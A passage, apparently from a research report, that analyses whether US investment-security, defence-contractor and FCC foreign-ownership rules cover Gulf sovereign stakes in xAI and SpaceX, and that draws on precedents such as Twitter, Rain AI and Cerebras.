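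xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX is a TID US business on all three grounds (technology, infrastructure and data). It holds X's messages, which are sensitive personal data. Its rockets are export-controlled, and rocket technology counts as critical whether the State Department controls it as a defence article or the Commerce Department controls it for missile-technology reasons. Its satellites count as infrastructure because the list includes any satellite system "providing services directly to the Department of Defense", as reproduced in the law firm Proskauer's *appendix a of 31 cfr 800*. SpaceX's Starshield network would qualify if it serves the Pentagon directly.

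The merger was also a new transaction for everyone who swapped xAI shares for SpaceX shares, so CFIUS could examine the rights that came with the new stock. The five-for-one stock split in May doesn't count as a new transaction, because a split that brings no new rights is exempt.

CFIUS might therefore have had no power to review an observer seat at the company in 2024. From March 2025 it could have reviewed one, but the investor could probably have chosen not to file. From February 2026 the investor would have had to file in advance. If any xAI shareholder from the Gulf was due to get an observer seat at SpaceX when the merger took effect on 2 February, the parties should have filed by 3 January, three days before xAI announced that it had completed Series E.

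### Whether Grok's weights are a critical technology

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A frontier model's weights count as a critical technology for CFIUS only if they fit a fixed definition, which the Treasury has no discretion to widen. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* lists defence articles, certain nuclear items, dangerous biological agents and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under a 2018 export law. It also includes goods and technology on Commerce's control list, but only if Commerce controls them for particular reasons, such as regional stability or an international agreement.

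Model weights briefly seemed about to qualify as critical technology. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule adding the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to its control list, citing regional stability. In May, shortly before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

In June 2026, Commerce restricted models without that rule. According to Lawfare, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This makes it harder to argue that export law doesn't cover weights, but it doesn't settle the CFIUS question. Commerce can require a single company to get a licence by writing to it, without adding anything to the control list. If it did that in June, the models did not become critical technologies under Part 800.

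Grok's weights are probably not a critical technology today, unless Commerce has listed them or SpaceX has adapted a version of the model for a weapon or some other controlled military use. Their status no longer affects whether SpaceX is a TID business, because its rockets and satellites already make it one, but it does affect which secrets count as technical information. A right to see unpublished rocket designs would be enough for CFIUS to review a Gulf investor's stake. A right to see only Grok's weights or training methods might not be enough, but CFIUS could review the stake if the investor also had a say in, for example, how SpaceX uses people's private messages.

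That result is strange for a company that many people now value for its AI. Commerce could fix it by adding model weights to the list, but this might do little about past deals. If Commerce used the 2018 law on emerging technologies, the rules would generally exempt investments that the parties had already completed or were bound to make. The exemption would not cover new rights granted after the listing.

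### The same 1 per cent, with and without an observer seat

Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund buys 1 per cent of SpaceX in Class A shares. At the listing price, the stake would cost about $17.7 billion and carry about 0.2 per cent of the votes. The table compares this purchase with one in which SpaceX also lets the fund send an observer to board meetings.

| Part of the test | Shares only | Shares and an observer seat |
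|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Yes | Yes |
| Control | No | No, since an observer cannot vote |
| TID US business | Yes | Yes |
| Access, board or decision right | None | Observer seat |
| CFIUS can review | No | Yes, as a covered investment |
| 25 per cent state-investor filing | No | No |
| Critical-technology filing | No | Yes, at least 30 days before closing |

The official examples use other percentages, but the results on review are the same. A foreign investor with 4 per cent of a critical-technology company and a board observer seat has made a covered investment, while a passive buyer of 7 per cent has not.

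The rule applies even if the observer never attends a meeting or learns anything useful. This makes it easy to apply but also easy to avoid, because a fund that wants to avoid CFIUS review can give up the seat and rely on its relationship with Musk. Lawyers for a sovereign fund would know this, so the absence of Gulf observers at SpaceX would be stronger evidence of good legal advice than of a lack of influence.

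The fund in the first column could also move into the second without buying more shares. If SpaceX gave it an observer seat a year later, that change in rights would be a covered transaction, and the fund would have to file before taking the seat.

### How long CFIUS can wait

CFIUS can open a review after a deal has closed. For three years after closing, any member agency can start one by filing a notice, if a senior enough official has reason to believe that CFIUS has jurisdiction over the deal and that the deal may raise security concerns. After that, only the committee's chair, the Treasury secretary, can start one, in consultation with the other members, according to the procedure reproduced on FindLaw. The chair has no final deadline, and the Congressional Research Service describes deals that nobody reported to CFIUS as open to review "indefinitely".

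The three-year period for the Twitter takeover ended in October 2025. After that, neither the Defense Department nor the Justice Department could start a review on its own of Qatar's $375 million investment or Prince Alwaleed's rollover. For the Series C purchases the period runs until December 2027, for the X merger until March 2028, and for the exchange into SpaceX stock until February 2029. The next president takes office in January 2029, so that administration's agencies will have only a few days to file a notice about the SpaceX exchange without the Treasury secretary.

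CFIUS can review a past deal only if it had jurisdiction over that deal in the first place. If a fund bought shares with no special rights in 2024 and has gained none since, CFIUS still cannot review its stake. Once CFIUS has cleared an investment, it can reopen the case only in narrow circumstances, such as when a party gave it false information or seriously breached its conditions. Buying more shares without gaining new rights does not count as a new covered investment.

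### What would decide each investor's case

Whether CFIUS could review QIA's 2022 Twitter investment depends mostly on the wording of QIA's information rights. Access to only accounts and forecasts would not have given CFIUS jurisdiction, but also being able to comment on how Twitter handled private messages probably would have. QIA later bought xAI stock in two rounds, so any side letters from 2024 and 2026 would need to be checked for similar rights.

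Prince Alwaleed's and Kingdom Holding's stakes in Twitter raise the same question. The size of the prince's rollover makes it more plausible that Musk agreed to consult him about something. CFIUS could review the prince's stake if Musk had to consult him on user data, but not if Musk only called him about the share price as a courtesy.

OIA's stake is the hardest of the xAI investments for CFIUS to review. Its only known purchase was in December 2024, when xAI may not have been a TID business, and OIA isn't known to have owned any X stock to swap in the 2025 merger. Even if it had an observer seat at xAI from the start, CFIUS might have had no transaction to review until OIA received SpaceX shares in February 2026. CFIUS's authority to review that transaction depends on whether OIA got any right at SpaceX along with the shares.

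CFIUS's power to review MGX's stakes in xAI depends on whether either purchase came with a board role or technical briefings. The concern about G42's past dealings with China would matter a great deal in a review, but it does not give CFIUS the power to begin one. There is some reason to doubt that xAI gave MGX technical access, since MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer has good commercial reasons to keep its methods from a rival's shareholder.

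Determining whether CFIUS can review HUMAIN's stake would require reading both the share agreement and the data-centre contract. If HUMAIN learns how Grok works only because it hosts the model, that is mainly a matter for export control. If the share purchase gave HUMAIN a say in SpaceX's decisions about satellites or user data, CFIUS can review the stake, and a say over satellites would probably also have required a filing.

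Whether CFIUS can review PIF's 154 million shares depends on when PIF bought them. Any it bought in or after the listing are very likely outside CFIUS's power, unless SpaceX gave PIF something that other buyers did not get. If PIF directly bought the shares it reportedly owned before the listing, the stricter test applied from the start, because SpaceX makes rockets. The same is true for Mubadala and the other Abu Dhabi companies that bought SpaceX stock while it was private. A contractual right to even one technical briefing would have required them to file with CFIUS, however few shares they held.

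## What happened when Gulf stakes were examined

US officials have examined many Gulf investments in American companies, but the details of only a few cases are public. Two of the most relevant involve AI chipmakers. A third, Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter, involved investors who now own part of SpaceX. It isn't publicly known whether CFIUS reviewed that deal.

### Twitter in 2022

A week before Musk's takeover of Twitter closed, Bloomberg reported that Biden administration officials were discussing a CFIUS review. According to Brookings' description of the report, they were concerned about Musk's stance on Russia. Fortune (2022) cited the foreign investors in his group, including Prince Alwaleed and QIA, as another possible ground for a review.

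Senator Chris Murphy focused on the Gulf money when he wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, on 31 October 2022, four days after the Twitter deal closed. Murphy (2022) put the combined Saudi and Qatari stakes at about 5 per cent of Twitter. He urged CFIUS "to immediately conduct a review", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Senator wants Twitter probe by CFIUS* (2022), which also raises the question of whether the committee had jurisdiction.

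Murphy argued that the Saudis had a clear interest in repressing political speech, and that American officials used Twitter to communicate with the public. He also found the decision to keep the shares suspicious in itself, because taking Musk's cash "would have been the financially sound thing to do", as he tweeted, according to Roll Call's *Murphy urges security review of Saudi stake in Twitter* (2022).

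The shares the prince kept seem to have been worth about $5.7 billion at SpaceX's listing price, three times their value in 2022. This gain is little evidence of his motives, because nobody in 2022 could have known that Twitter stock would become stock in an AI lab and then in a rocket company.

Brookings made the fullest case for a review and backed it with precedents. In 2016 a subsidiary of a Chinese state-backed company dropped a plan to buy 15 per cent of Western Digital after reports of a CFIUS investigation. CFIUS's concerns about personal data later led the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it. In 2020 President Trump ordered a Chinese company to sell the software firm StayNTouch more than a year after buying it. These cases show that the US government can intervene even when a stake is small or a purchase is complete. But all three investors were Chinese, so the cases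 are a weak guide to how CFIUS would treat a Saudi prince.

Brookings appears to have been wrong that the investors' ties to the Saudi and Qatari governments had probably triggered a mandatory filing. The filing rule for state-backed investors starts at 25 per cent of the votes, and Qatar's $375 million was less than 1 per cent of the purchase price. Brookings argued more convincingly that CFIUS had good reason to investigate if the investors had access to information or a say in decisions. The obvious place to start would have been the information rights that large investors reportedly got.

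The Saudi government had also tried to manipulate Twitter from outside. In 2018, according to Brookings, it flooded the site with thousands of automated accounts praising the crown prince, which Twitter then suspended. This is good evidence that the kingdom wanted to influence what people read there. It also shows that a government can try this without owning shares, although friendly owners might be slower to remove such accounts.

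President Biden seemed to agree with Murphy at a press conference soon after the letter, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *A senator thinks Elon Musk's foreign entanglements are a problem*. Yellen at first said there was "no basis" for investigating the purchase, and Murphy told CNN he didn't understand her decision, as Fox News' *Sen. Murphy says he doesn't 'understand' Yellen's claim* reported. On 30 November she changed her position, saying that if there were risks, "it would be appropriate for Cfius to take a look", according to Condon and Korte (2022).

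The outcome of any CFIUS review is not publicly known. The Saudi holders kept a large stake through the later mergers, so CFIUS evidently didn't force them out. It may have cleared the deal, attached conditions or never opened a case.

### A forced sale at Rain and a slow clearance at Cerebras

The US government took a harder line with Rain AI, a small Californian company that designed chips modelled on the brain. Its early backers included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2022 Prosperity7, the venture fund of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, led a $25 million funding round for Rain. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. CFIUS has not published its reasons.

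Rain's whole funding round was less than a hundredth of what HUMAIN later put into xAI, so being small does not protect an investment from CFIUS. The most likely reason the outcome differed from Twitter's is that Rain designed AI chips, which the United States was trying hard to keep from China. Prosperity7 may also have had stronger rights than Twitter's Gulf investors, because the lead investor in a start-up often gets a board seat.

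The Congressional Research Service's list of deals that presidents have blocked includes no Gulf buyer. It leaves out cases like Rain, in which investors sell under pressure before the president has to act. In 2025, seven deals were abandoned after CFIUS could not find acceptable conditions or proposed conditions that the parties refused.

When Cerebras, another Californian chip company, applied to list its shares in September 2024, the Abu Dhabi company G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of its stock. Purchases by G42 also accounted for 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of that year. According to Cerebras's listing documents, the companies had notified CFIUS of the share purchase but then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only nonvoting stock. They asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction.

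The review nevertheless delayed the listing, and Cerebras announced only at the end of March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. The company withdrew its listing application that October. By December it was preparing to file again, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

Senate Democrats count the clearance among the decisions that favoured the UAE after Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives bought into World Liberty Financial. The clearance came about ten weeks after Trump took office, so the change of administration may have mattered. It may also have an ordinary explanation. CFIUS has 90 days to decide a case, or 105 in extraordinary circumstances, but companies often withdraw a difficult filing and resubmit it, which restarts the clock. Of the 61 notices withdrawn in 2025, parties refiled 51. G42 had also already given up its votes.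 The public facts don't show whether Trump's officials changed the result or only finished the case.

Among xAI's investors, HUMAIN most resembles G42, because each bought shares in an American AI company it did business with. The Cerebras case suggests that officials may examine that combination closely even when the shares carry no votes. However, G42 accounted for most of Cerebras's sales, and HUMAIN is not known to supply a large share of SpaceX's revenue.

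### What CFIUS can make an investor give up

CFIUS usually negotiates its conditions with the parties to a deal. It adopted conditions in 25 of the 207 cases that parties formally notified in 2025, according to its annual report. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions.

Some conditions take votes away from the foreign investor. Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, government-approved Americans vote the investor's shares. Other conditions limit what the investor can learn, for example by barring the company from sharing technical secrets with it or restricting communication between them. CFIUS can also require an investor to get approval before buying more shares or acquiring new rights.

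Taking away PIF's votes would change little, because it has so few. A limit on technical information would do more to protect SpaceX. A limit on communication would address informal influence more directly, but it would be hard to enforce against an investor whose government has other business with Musk. For a fund that is passive today, the most useful condition might be requiring approval before it gains new rights, since that would stop SpaceX from quietly adding an observer seat later.

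CFIUS agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 to check compliance, and the committee formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing. In February 2026 the Justice Department went to court to enforce a presidential order requiring Chinese owners to sell a company. It was the first such case in a federal district court, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

The law firm Dechert thinks the Trump administration may prefer narrower, simpler conditions, though it notes that CFIUS was already using conditions less often in 2024. A Gulf fund filing today might therefore sign a short letter of assurance instead of the long security agreement it would once have signed.

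The terms can also go beyond conventional security concerns. To buy U.S. Steel in 2025, Japan's Nippon Steel promised $11 billion of investment and gave the US government a "golden share" with a say in some company decisions. O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025) argues that politics has increasingly affected CFIUS under both parties, and advises investors to consider whether their home country is negotiating trade or other deals with the administration. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have been negotiating with it over AI chips. The paper relies mainly on one unusual steel deal, but if its argument is right, a decision to clear a Gulf fund could reflect diplomacy as much as a judgement that the investment is safe.

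### Has CFIUS reviewed a stake in xAI or SpaceX?

There is no known public record of a CFIUS review of any stake in xAI or SpaceX held by QIA, OIA, MGX, Kingdom Holding or HUMAIN. This is weak evidence that no review took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep what investors tell it confidential, including the fact that they have filed.

A CFIUS review usually becomes public only if a president makes a decision, a company discloses it or someone leaks it. Rain's case came out through unnamed sources. Cerebras had reason to disclose its review, which could have cost it a large investment while it was trying to go public. SpaceX had less reason to mention CFIUS when it listed, because the Gulf investors had already paid for their xAI stock. Even a condition on HUMAIN's access to information might have seemed too minor to include in the prospectus.

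CFIUS can also look into a deal without requiring a filing. In 2025 it identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had reported. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in only nine. If CFIUS had questioned xAI about its investors, it most likely would not have asked for a filing.

The annual report, however, counts filings by country. A notice is a full filing, and a declaration is a shorter one that CFIUS must answer within 30 days.

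| Investor's home country | Notices in 2023 / 2024 / 2025 | Declarations in 2023 / 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 / 21 / 18 | 2 / 7 / 6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 / 6 / 4 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Qatar | 1 / 4 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Kuwait | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Bahrain | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Oman | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

These figures are most informative about Oman, because no Omani investor appears in three years of filings. OIA therefore very probably did not go through a CFIUS review when it bought xAI shares in December 2024 or during the following year.

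QIA reportedly invested in both xAI and Anthropic in September 2025, but Qatari investors made only one filing that year, so at least one of those investments appears to have had no filing in 2025. The one filing concerned a company that makes or develops critical technology. That company was probably not xAI, because it is doubtful that xAI made or developed such technology before it joined SpaceX. QIA could still have filed over xAI in 2026, because the funding round closed that January.

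Saudi investors submitted no notices in 2023, so a full review of the prince's Twitter stake that year is unlikely. However, they submitted two declarations that year, and a review could have begun in late 2022. HUMAIN's purchase is harder to assess. If HUMAIN had to file before buying its xAI shares, it would probably have done so in late 2025, and one of that year's seven Saudi filings could be HUMAIN's.

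Emirati investors made 24 filings in 2025, tying the UAE with Canada and France for fourth place, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report*. The total doesn't show how many of those filings, if any, came from MGX.

These inferences are limited because the tables leave out any filing that CFIUS decided was outside its jurisdiction, which might include a filing about a small passive stake. They can also count the same deal more than once if the parties withdraw and refile, and a fund that invests through a company elsewhere might appear under another country. The figures for 2026, which will cover the exchange of xAI stock for SpaceX shares, will probably not appear until the second half of 2027.

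Most of the Gulf investors in xAI probably never filed with CFIUS. An investor with no special rights could reasonably conclude that it didn't need to. But a fund about to invest billions might file anyway for protection from later reviews, particularly a fund from Abu Dhabi, where investors often deal with CFIUS.

### From scrutiny of China ties to a fast track

In 2023 the Biden administration was reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions by Gulf funds, including deals by PIF and by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to people quoted by The Spokesman-Review. Officials worried about the funds' ties to China. CFIUS asked to see several funds' internal books, but the funds balked at opening their full records to a foreign government.

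The newspaper reported six Emirati notices for 2022, and CFIUS counted 22 for 2023. Tougher scrutiny may explain some of the increase, because difficult cases are refiled more often, but Gulf funds were also investing more in the United States. Scrutiny didn't necessarily stop a deal. Mubadala considered adding an American investor to win approval for its purchase of a stake in Fortress, a New York investment firm, and the purchase closed in 2024.

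Trump changed the emphasis on 21 February 2025 with the America First Investment Policy. In it, he welcomed passive investment, directed the Treasury to create a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries, and specifically mentioned sovereign wealth funds. In return, investors would have to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury.

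The Treasury's answer is the Known Investor Program. An investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before filing a deal, so that officials could then spend less time on background checks. The Treasury began with a confidential pilot for a sample of frequent filers, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). It asked for public comments on the full version on 9 February 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026).

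The programme had still not opened by September 2026. The United States expected to introduce it in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

It is unclear whether Gulf funds will qualify. The policy mentions sovereign wealth funds, which suggests that the administration wants some of them to qualify, and the Treasury asked whether it should adapt its questionnaire for them. Emirati investors also submitted more notices between 2023 and 2025 than investors from any country except China and Japan, so the UAE is an obvious source of frequent filers. The names of the pilot's participants are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether MGX or Mubadala took part.

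The questions about China are the main obstacle. Under the proposal, investors would disclose their partners in adversary countries, their business there and their suppliers of hardware and software, according to Milbank's *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026). Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* adds that they would have to describe planned investments in those countries. Several Gulf funds didn't want to show CFIUS some of this information in 2023. A fund might answer more readily in exchange for faster approval, but honest answers could disqualify it.

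CFIUS already has one way to recognise a state fund as independent. It can waive the mandatory filing for state-backed investors if a fund shows that its government doesn't direct its investments and that the fund has cooperated with CFIUS before. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

The Known Investor Program would probably make little difference to the current Gulf stakes in SpaceX, because it speeds up approval and a fund that passively holds ordinary shares doesn't need approval. The programme would matter more if the fund wanted an observer seat or technical briefings. It could also improve oversight, because CFIUS would learn about the fund's Chinese business before the fund made any request.

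### What Congress has asked for

Murphy's 2022 letter is still the clearest congressional request for a CFIUS review of Gulf investors in one of Musk's companies. In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to the Defense Department about Chinese investors in SpaceX, citing its purchase of xAI as a reason for urgency. They also asked whether CFIUS should review foreign investments in SpaceX, PYMNTS reported. That question is broad enough to include the Gulf funds, but the letter was about Chinese investors.

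Warren and Kim also wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about an Emirati stake in a different company, World Liberty Financial. In June, Warren asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay SpaceX's listing, mainly because of its valuation and the powers it gave insiders, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026).

This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. They are likely to investigate how SpaceX won its government contracts and Musk's limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026). *SpaceX Lobbyists With Democratic Ties Hired Ahead of Probes* (Williams, 2026) also lists China and Musk's role in the Trump administration as likely subjects. SpaceX has hired five lobbyists with Democratic ties.

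Neither account mentions the Gulf investors. A contracts inquiry could still cover them if it examined who owns the company and what SpaceX has promised those owners. Committees could subpoena xAI's old investor agreements and any side letters from SpaceX instead of relying on CFIUS. Those documents would show whether QIA, MGX or HUMAIN ever had a right that would let CFIUS review its stake.

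## Rules for defence contractors and satellite operators

SpaceX does classified work, so it is also subject to the Defense Department's FOCI rules. These apply for as long as it holds a security clearance and cover its contracts and debts as well as its shareholders. SpaceX's filings with the Pentagon could therefore still list a fund that never had to file with CFIUS.

Before its listing, SpaceX told investors that some of its government contracts require facility security clearances, which make a company eligible to handle classified information. Without them, it said, it might be "unable to bid on, win, or perform certain classified programs". It referred to "factors outside of our control" but did not name foreign ownership as one of them.

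### What the Pentagon means by foreign influence

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) are in Part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. Under the text on eCFR, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has not used that power, which can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board.

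PIF's quarter of one per cent of the votes gives it no such power. The test also excludes much of what worries critics of the Gulf stakes. If a fund learned how SpaceX trains Grok, or persuaded Musk to treat a Gulf government's accounts on X leniently, that would be foreign influence in the ordinary sense, but it would not be FOCI unless it affected classified work.

Officials weigh eight factors together. They consider the type of information the company would see, its record of obeying the law, and any penalties for transferring technology without permission. They also consider the source and extent of the foreign stake, including stakes in parent companies, and whether a foreign government owns any part of the company. The remaining factors are espionage against American targets, security agreements between the United States and the foreign country, and anything else that shows a foreign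 interest could influence the company.

Two of these factors count against even a small Saudi state holding. Government ownership counts whether it is "in whole or in part", with no minimum, and Saudi agents have worked inside Twitter. Saudi Arabia's defence ties with the United States count in its favour. The regulation assigns no weights to the factors, so much depends on the officials who apply it.

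### What SpaceX has to declare

A contractor declares its foreign ties on the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), known as the SF 328, and must submit a new form when its answers change significantly. It must report any foreign person who owns 5 per cent or more of any class of its stock. The instructions also cover investors from one country whose combined holdings reach 5 per cent.

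PIF, HUMAIN, Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed have at most about 261 million SpaceX shares between them, or 3 to 3.5 per cent of Class A. To reach 5 per cent they would need another 110 to 150 million shares, which would have cost $16 billion to $23 billion at the end-September price.

The Emirati investors are harder to rule out. MGX, Mubadala and the other Abu Dhabi companies have not published the size of their stakes, and SpaceX's public list of large shareholders would show only those that individually hold more than 5 per cent. Together they could hold 5 per cent of Class A shares, roughly 3 per cent of the whole company, without appearing on that list, though no public evidence shows that they hold that much.

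xAI might have had to report its Gulf investors if it had filed this form itself before the merger. HUMAIN's $3 billion bought about 15 per cent of the Series E stock, and Kingdom Holding's two purchases came to about 6 per cent of Series B and 7 per cent of Series C. All three exceed the threshold if each series counts as a class, which is debatable. After the merger HUMAIN had only about 0.4 per cent of SpaceX's Class A shares. So the same investment became less visible on the form just as HUMAIN became part-owner of a company with far more sensitive government work.

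Ownership is the first of nine questions on the form. A contractor must also declare foreign debts, foreign directors and managers, and contracts or side letters with foreign persons. It must report if one foreign source provided 5 per cent or more of its revenue or net income, or if all foreign sources together provided 15 per cent. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the 2025 revision added side letters to the form and cut the combined threshold from 30 per cent. SpaceX sells satellite internet around the world, so it very probably has to answer yes to several questions. Officials assess the risk after a yes answer, which is not in itself a finding of FOCI.

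HUMAIN's data-centre agreement belongs on the form however few shares HUMAIN owns. A letter promising QIA regular briefings would also have to be listed, though perhaps not in much detail. A company with many foreign arrangements may summarise the minor ones by country if they are unrelated to defence and bring in less than 5 per cent of its income. This option excludes suppliers of computing services, so SpaceX would have to identify them individually.

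The instructions also cover informal pressure. When brokers or other nominees hold 5 per cent or more of a class of a contractor's voting stock, as is normal for a listed company, the contractor must report whether any investor has tried to influence its management appointments, policies or strategy, "whether or not successful". It isn't clear whether "any investor" includes those with less than 5 per cent. If it does, SpaceX should report a Gulf fund's attempt to change its strategy even if Musk ignored it.

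Knowingly giving a false answer on these forms is a crime, so the completed forms would be better evidence about side letters than most public information. But the government treats them as controlled information and can refuse freedom-of-information requests for them. A congressional committee investigating SpaceX's contracts would have good reason to ask for them.

### What officials can require

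If officials find a problem, they can choose from several remedies, depending mainly on how much power the investor has.

| Remedy | When officials may use it | What it does | Fit with a 1 per cent Gulf stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board names the investor and its shares, and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information | The most likely remedy, if officials wanted one |
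| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but no effective control | At least one US citizen with a security clearance joins the board as an outside director | Only if SpaceX granted a seat |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need separate approval | None |
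| Voting trust or proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Approved US citizens take over the investor's votes | None |

A board resolution would place very little burden on SpaceX. The government-wide version, in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, also includes a promise to keep the investor out of positions from which it could influence policies affecting classified work. Neither regulation specifies whether a board observer counts as board representation, so if the investor had an observer seat, officials would have to decide whether a resolution was still enough.

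Officials can also address foreign influence that doesn't come from owning shares. They can ask a contractor to change or end a foreign contract, rely less on foreign income, clear problem debts or separate its classified work from the rest of the business. CFIUS would normally have no jurisdiction over HUMAIN's data-centre agreement, but the Pentagon could object if the agreement threatened classified work.

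The most severe penalty is losing the clearance, which would be hard to impose on SpaceX because the Pentagon depends on the company for most of its larger launches. Under the rules, a contractor can normally keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that classified information is at risk.

### What came from xAI and what came with SpaceX

xAI had military business of its own before the merger. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agreement alone did not bring xAI under the FOCI rules, which apply to companies that need access to classified information. A company can sell the Pentagon an AI model for unclassified work without a facility clearance.

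In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the department's unclassified and classified networks. Classified use makes it more likely that xAI held a facility clearance, since someone has to install and maintain the model there. But a cleared cloud company could do that work, and there is no public confirmation that xAI had its own clearance.

The merger brought xAI's Gulf investors under the FOCI rules from February 2026 through SpaceX's satellite work, whether or not Grok had already done so. SpaceX builds and launches spy satellites, and it already had clearances. Officials consider the owners of a contractor's ultimate parent, and they can accept a single form for a whole corporate family.

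### A wider disclosure rule, still on paper in July

The Pentagon wants to extend this disclosure to companies without classified work. Congress called for the change in 2019, and the department published a proposal on 7 May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Companies bidding for contracts above $5 million would have to file the SF 328 and identify their beneficial owners. These are the people or firms with the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the shares are in someone else's name, according to SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the contractor would have 90 days from the award to start reducing it.

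The department estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, including subcontractors and unsuccessful bidders. The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 6 July.

The rule would probably change little for SpaceX, which already has to file this form to keep its clearances. It would have mattered more to xAI in 2025, when it was a separate company with Gulf shareholders and a large Pentagon agreement. But xAI might still have been exempt, because Grok is sold to the public and its military use could easily have counted as commercial. The proposal exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract poses a security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes.

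The department had not yet chosen that senior official when it published the proposal. Lawyers and industry groups complained that the commercial exemption was unclear and that the rule could delay purchases, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The exemption is probably the most important part of the rule for AI companies, because most sell the military a version of a product that anyone can buy.

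### Foreign ownership of radio licences

SpaceX also needs radio licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to run Starlink. The Communications Act bars foreign governments from holding such licences themselves. It also limits foreign ownership of broadcasters and common carriers (companies that offer communications services to the public). Foreign investors may own or vote no more than 20 per cent of the licence holder. If an American parent controls the licence holder, the limit on the parent is 25 per cent, and the FCC can allow more.

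These limits may not apply to every Starlink licence, because the FCC does not treat every satellite operator as a common carrier. The limits could become more important as SpaceX moves into mobile-phone service. In May, the FCC (2026) approved the transfer of about 65 megahertz of spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar to SpaceX for a network that connects satellites directly to phones.

Unlike CFIUS, the FCC adds all foreign investors together, so a 1 per cent Gulf stake counts towards the same limit as shares owned by Canadian pension funds. The total is still unlikely to be a problem. Shareholders other than Musk have only 17.6 per cent of SpaceX's votes, which is below the stricter limit of 20 per cent even if all of them were foreign. The limits also apply to ownership, where the margin is less certain. Musk's trust owned 41.7 per cent of the stock while the FCC was considering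 the EchoStar deal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Levin*, so foreign investors would have needed more than a third of the remaining shares to own 20 per cent of the company. The known Saudi stakes come to less than 2 per cent.

Some broadcasters and airlines have charters that cap foreign shareholdings to keep the company within foreign ownership limits. Based on the disclosed figures, SpaceX does not need such a cap to keep the Gulf funds' holdings within those limits.

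The telecoms analyst Blair Levin doubted that even undisclosed Chinese ownership would stop the EchoStar deal. He expected the FCC, at most, to make SpaceX remove the Chinese investor, and he thought CFIUS was unlikely to delay the deal given Musk's good relations with the Trump administration. If he was right about Chinese ownership, the FCC is unlikely to object to a Saudi stake of one or two percent.

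The State Department's arms-export rules, which also cover rocket technology, are even further from applying to these stakes. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control*, a company counts as foreign-owned only when foreigners own more than half of its voting securities.

### The investors behind Tomales Bay

All these thresholds can be applied only if the company and the government know who the investors are. The investor list that Elliott and Kaplan obtained in June 2026 shows how difficult that can be. It came from a Delaware lawsuit involving Tomales Bay Capital, whose founder, Iqbaljit Kahlon, bought SpaceX shares and sold wealthy investors stakes in funds that held them. Tomales Bay fought to keep the list sealed and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court.

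ProPublica reported that at least a dozen investors on the list had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, and that each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. An entity owned by David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture firm MPCi, invested $15 million in 2020. MPCi had also backed Chinese space companies, including two that the United States later sanctioned for allegedly helping the Russian mercenary group Wagner. ProPublica found no evidence that Su did anything improper, and MPCi said that he was a Singaporean citizen and had received no non-public information about SpaceX.

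The list also includes two entries linked to Qatar:

- Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. Kahlon told SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family.
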